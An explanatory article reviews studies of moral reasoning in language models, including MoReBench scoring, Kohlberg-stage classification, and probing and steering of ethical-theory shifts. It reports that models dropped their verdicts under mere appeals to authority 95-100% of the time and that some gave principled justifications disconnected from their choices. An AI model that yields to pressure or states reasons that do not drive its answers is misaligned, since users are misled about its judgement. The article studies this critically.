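More general criteria are almost always easier to meet, so higher scores don't by themselves show that the old criteria were unfair. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either the two reason about equally well, or the new criteria no longer distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. MoReBench includes material that could help decide between these explanations. For 30 dilemmas, experts deliberately wrote analyses of low, medium and high quality, and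 these received significantly different scores under the original criteria. If the poor analyses scored nearly the same as the good ones under the rewritten criteria, those criteria would no longer measure the quality of reasoning.

Those analyses also provide a human comparison, which Zhu and Lazar say is missing. The philosophers' high-quality analyses, of about 500 words each, scored 0.53 on average, and a second set arguing for the opposite conclusions scored 0.55. If 0.53 means 53 out of 100, all 13 models did better than the philosophers. But the formula printed in the MoReBench article counts an unsatisfied criterion as −1 instead of 0. On that scale, 0.53 is equivalent to about 77 out of 100, higher than any of the 13 models scored on the original criteria. So we can't tell from the published figures whether the models did better or worse than the philosophers.

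Lazar co-wrote both this optimistic article and the earlier, sceptical survey. The two are compatible, because the survey argues that existing tests can't establish moral competence, while the article argues that a low score on one of them can't establish incompetence. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results concern structured dilemmas and don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. But they go too far in concluding that models can weigh considerations and provide a reasonable analysis, because they also say that their method can't check an analysis for logical errors or coherence.

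### High principles and conflicting choices

Kasat and colleagues reach a much more negative conclusion from how models justify their choices. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. They asked the models for a direct answer, asked them to reason step by step, or told them to respond as a moral philosopher.

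The researchers classified the responses using the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At stages 1 and 2, people appeal to punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, they appeal to other people's expectations and to rules, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as universal rights. 86% of the models' responses fell into stages 5 and 6. The researchers put the figure for people at about 20%, with about half at stage 4.

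They describe the models' behaviour as "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally underlies such language. The stage distribution is weak evidence for this, because a model trained on books and essays might favour abstract principles whether or not it reasons. The human figures are also only approximate. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment as a source for them, but that study collected people's choices about crashes involving self-driving cars and did not measure Kohlberg's stages.

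They also found that models tended to stay at the same stage across all six dilemmas, and inferred that the responses were "logically indistinguishable". But a stage is a single number that leaves out most of the content of a response. A model can appeal to the right to life in the Heinz dilemma and to respect for persons in a dilemma about a promise. Both responses would count as stage 5 or 6, even though the model gave different reasons suited to different cases.

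Cases of "moral decoupling" are more relevant to the link between reasons and verdicts. In these cases, a model gives a stage 5 or 6 justification for a choice that the researchers associate with stage 3 or 4. Justifications and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch was largest for GPT-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, which developers had trained specifically to reason.

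Kohlberg's scheme classifies reasons, so a choice by itself probably has no stage. People can support either answer to the Heinz dilemma at any stage. For example, Heinz might not steal the drug because he fears prison or because he believes that everyone has a right to their property. A principled argument for a law-abiding choice may therefore be consistent. A response would be contradictory if it ranked life above property and then told Heinz to let his wife die, but the stage labels can't distinguish that response from a consistent one.

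Kasat and colleagues used language models as judges and present their similar average stages (5.42 from GPT-4, 5.47 from Claude Sonnet and 5.35 from Llama-3) as a sign of reliability, but judges can give similar averages and still disagree about individual responses. All three models have also had training that probably rewards talk of rights and dignity, so they could all tend to rate such language highly. The researchers acknowledge this risk and accept that the definitions of the highest stages resemble the aims of that training. They recommend checking the labels against human ratings, which they did not collect.

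### From one step to the next

Researchers can follow the reasoning in a response step by step instead of giving the whole response one label. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge 1,200 scenarios in four steps. GPT-oss-120b then divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The theories base morality on duties, consequences, character, principles that nobody could reasonably reject, or bargains between self-interested people.

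The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of responses kept the same leading theory throughout. These changes could be fairly small shifts in emphasis, because the leading theory in a step most often had only about 35 of the 100 points divided among five theories.

Models seem to judge more accurately when they can mix theories, at least when the prompt sets out the steps. In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, accuracy was 60.8% when models answered in steps and could use any theory. It was 53.4% when they had to use one assigned theory in every step, and about 54% without the steps. This fits the idea that several kinds of consideration bear on most cases, though some of the assigned theories may have suited the questions badly.

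Huang and colleagues also looked for the theories inside Llama and Qwen. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. If h is the list of numbers at the end of a step, the probe predicts the division of points as

softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are weights learned from examples. The probe's error was 17% to 22% lower than that of a program that always predicted the average division for that step. So the internal numbers contain some information about which theory the step drew on.

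But the researchers recorded these numbers just after the model had written the step. If the step was about duties, the numbers would probably reflect that, even if duties had no effect on the model's verdict.

To test for an effect, the researchers added a list of numbers to each model that pointed from responses with shifting theories towards responses with a stable one. Before this change, responses that kept one theory were more accurate than those that shifted, by 2.8 points in Qwen and 1.3 points in Llama. Afterwards, the gap grew to 4.0 points in Qwen, but in Llama the responses that kept one theory were 0.2 points less accurate. Only the altered models ran in a compressed form, so the compression could account for some of the difference. The researchers don't claim that the intervention improved reasoning.

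They also tried to talk Llama and Qwen out of their verdicts by stressing different consequences, citing an authority or appealing to emotion. The models reported changing their judgement in 68.3% of attempts when their reasoning had kept to one theory, and in 88.3% when it had shifted. This difference is uncertain because there were only 40 responses, each challenged in three ways. The high rate in both groups matters more. Some of the arguments may have justified a change of mind, but appeals to authority succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, which suggests that the models' stated reasons did little to stop them from changing their verdicts.

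### What would count as evidence?

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes a set of tests. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, describes the proposals and quotes co-author Joshua May, a philosopher.

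By this account, evidence of competence would have to come from several kinds of test:

- New cases, written to mislead a model that guesses the expected answer. Models have probably read the standard dilemmas along with people's comments on them. One of the proposed cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
- The same case in different wordings and formats. Models have sometimes given opposite answers to a question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.
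- Versions of a case that differ in one detail, which matters morally in some versions and not in others. Lying to a spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday.

The last kind would quickly separate the two programs that judge broken promises. The verdict should depend on whether someone is in danger, not on where the rescue happens. Program B changes its verdict when the rescue moves from a river to a hospital car park, but not when the danger is removed. A model can't pass by never changing its verdict or by changing it every time. Passing would not prove that it reasons as people do, but each well-chosen pair of cases rules out some of the shortcuts that could explain its success.

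The roadmap has no similar test for moral disagreement between cultures. It suggests that testing for it may require an international effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures, since a detail that matters in one place may be irrelevant in another.

May does not believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, considers today's models closer to it than most people believe, and probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. They disagree partly about what competence means. Lazar distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied the first. A model that listed every consideration in the promise case but reached its verdict because of the word "hospital" would do well on Lazar's first kind of competence and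 fail the roadmap's standard.
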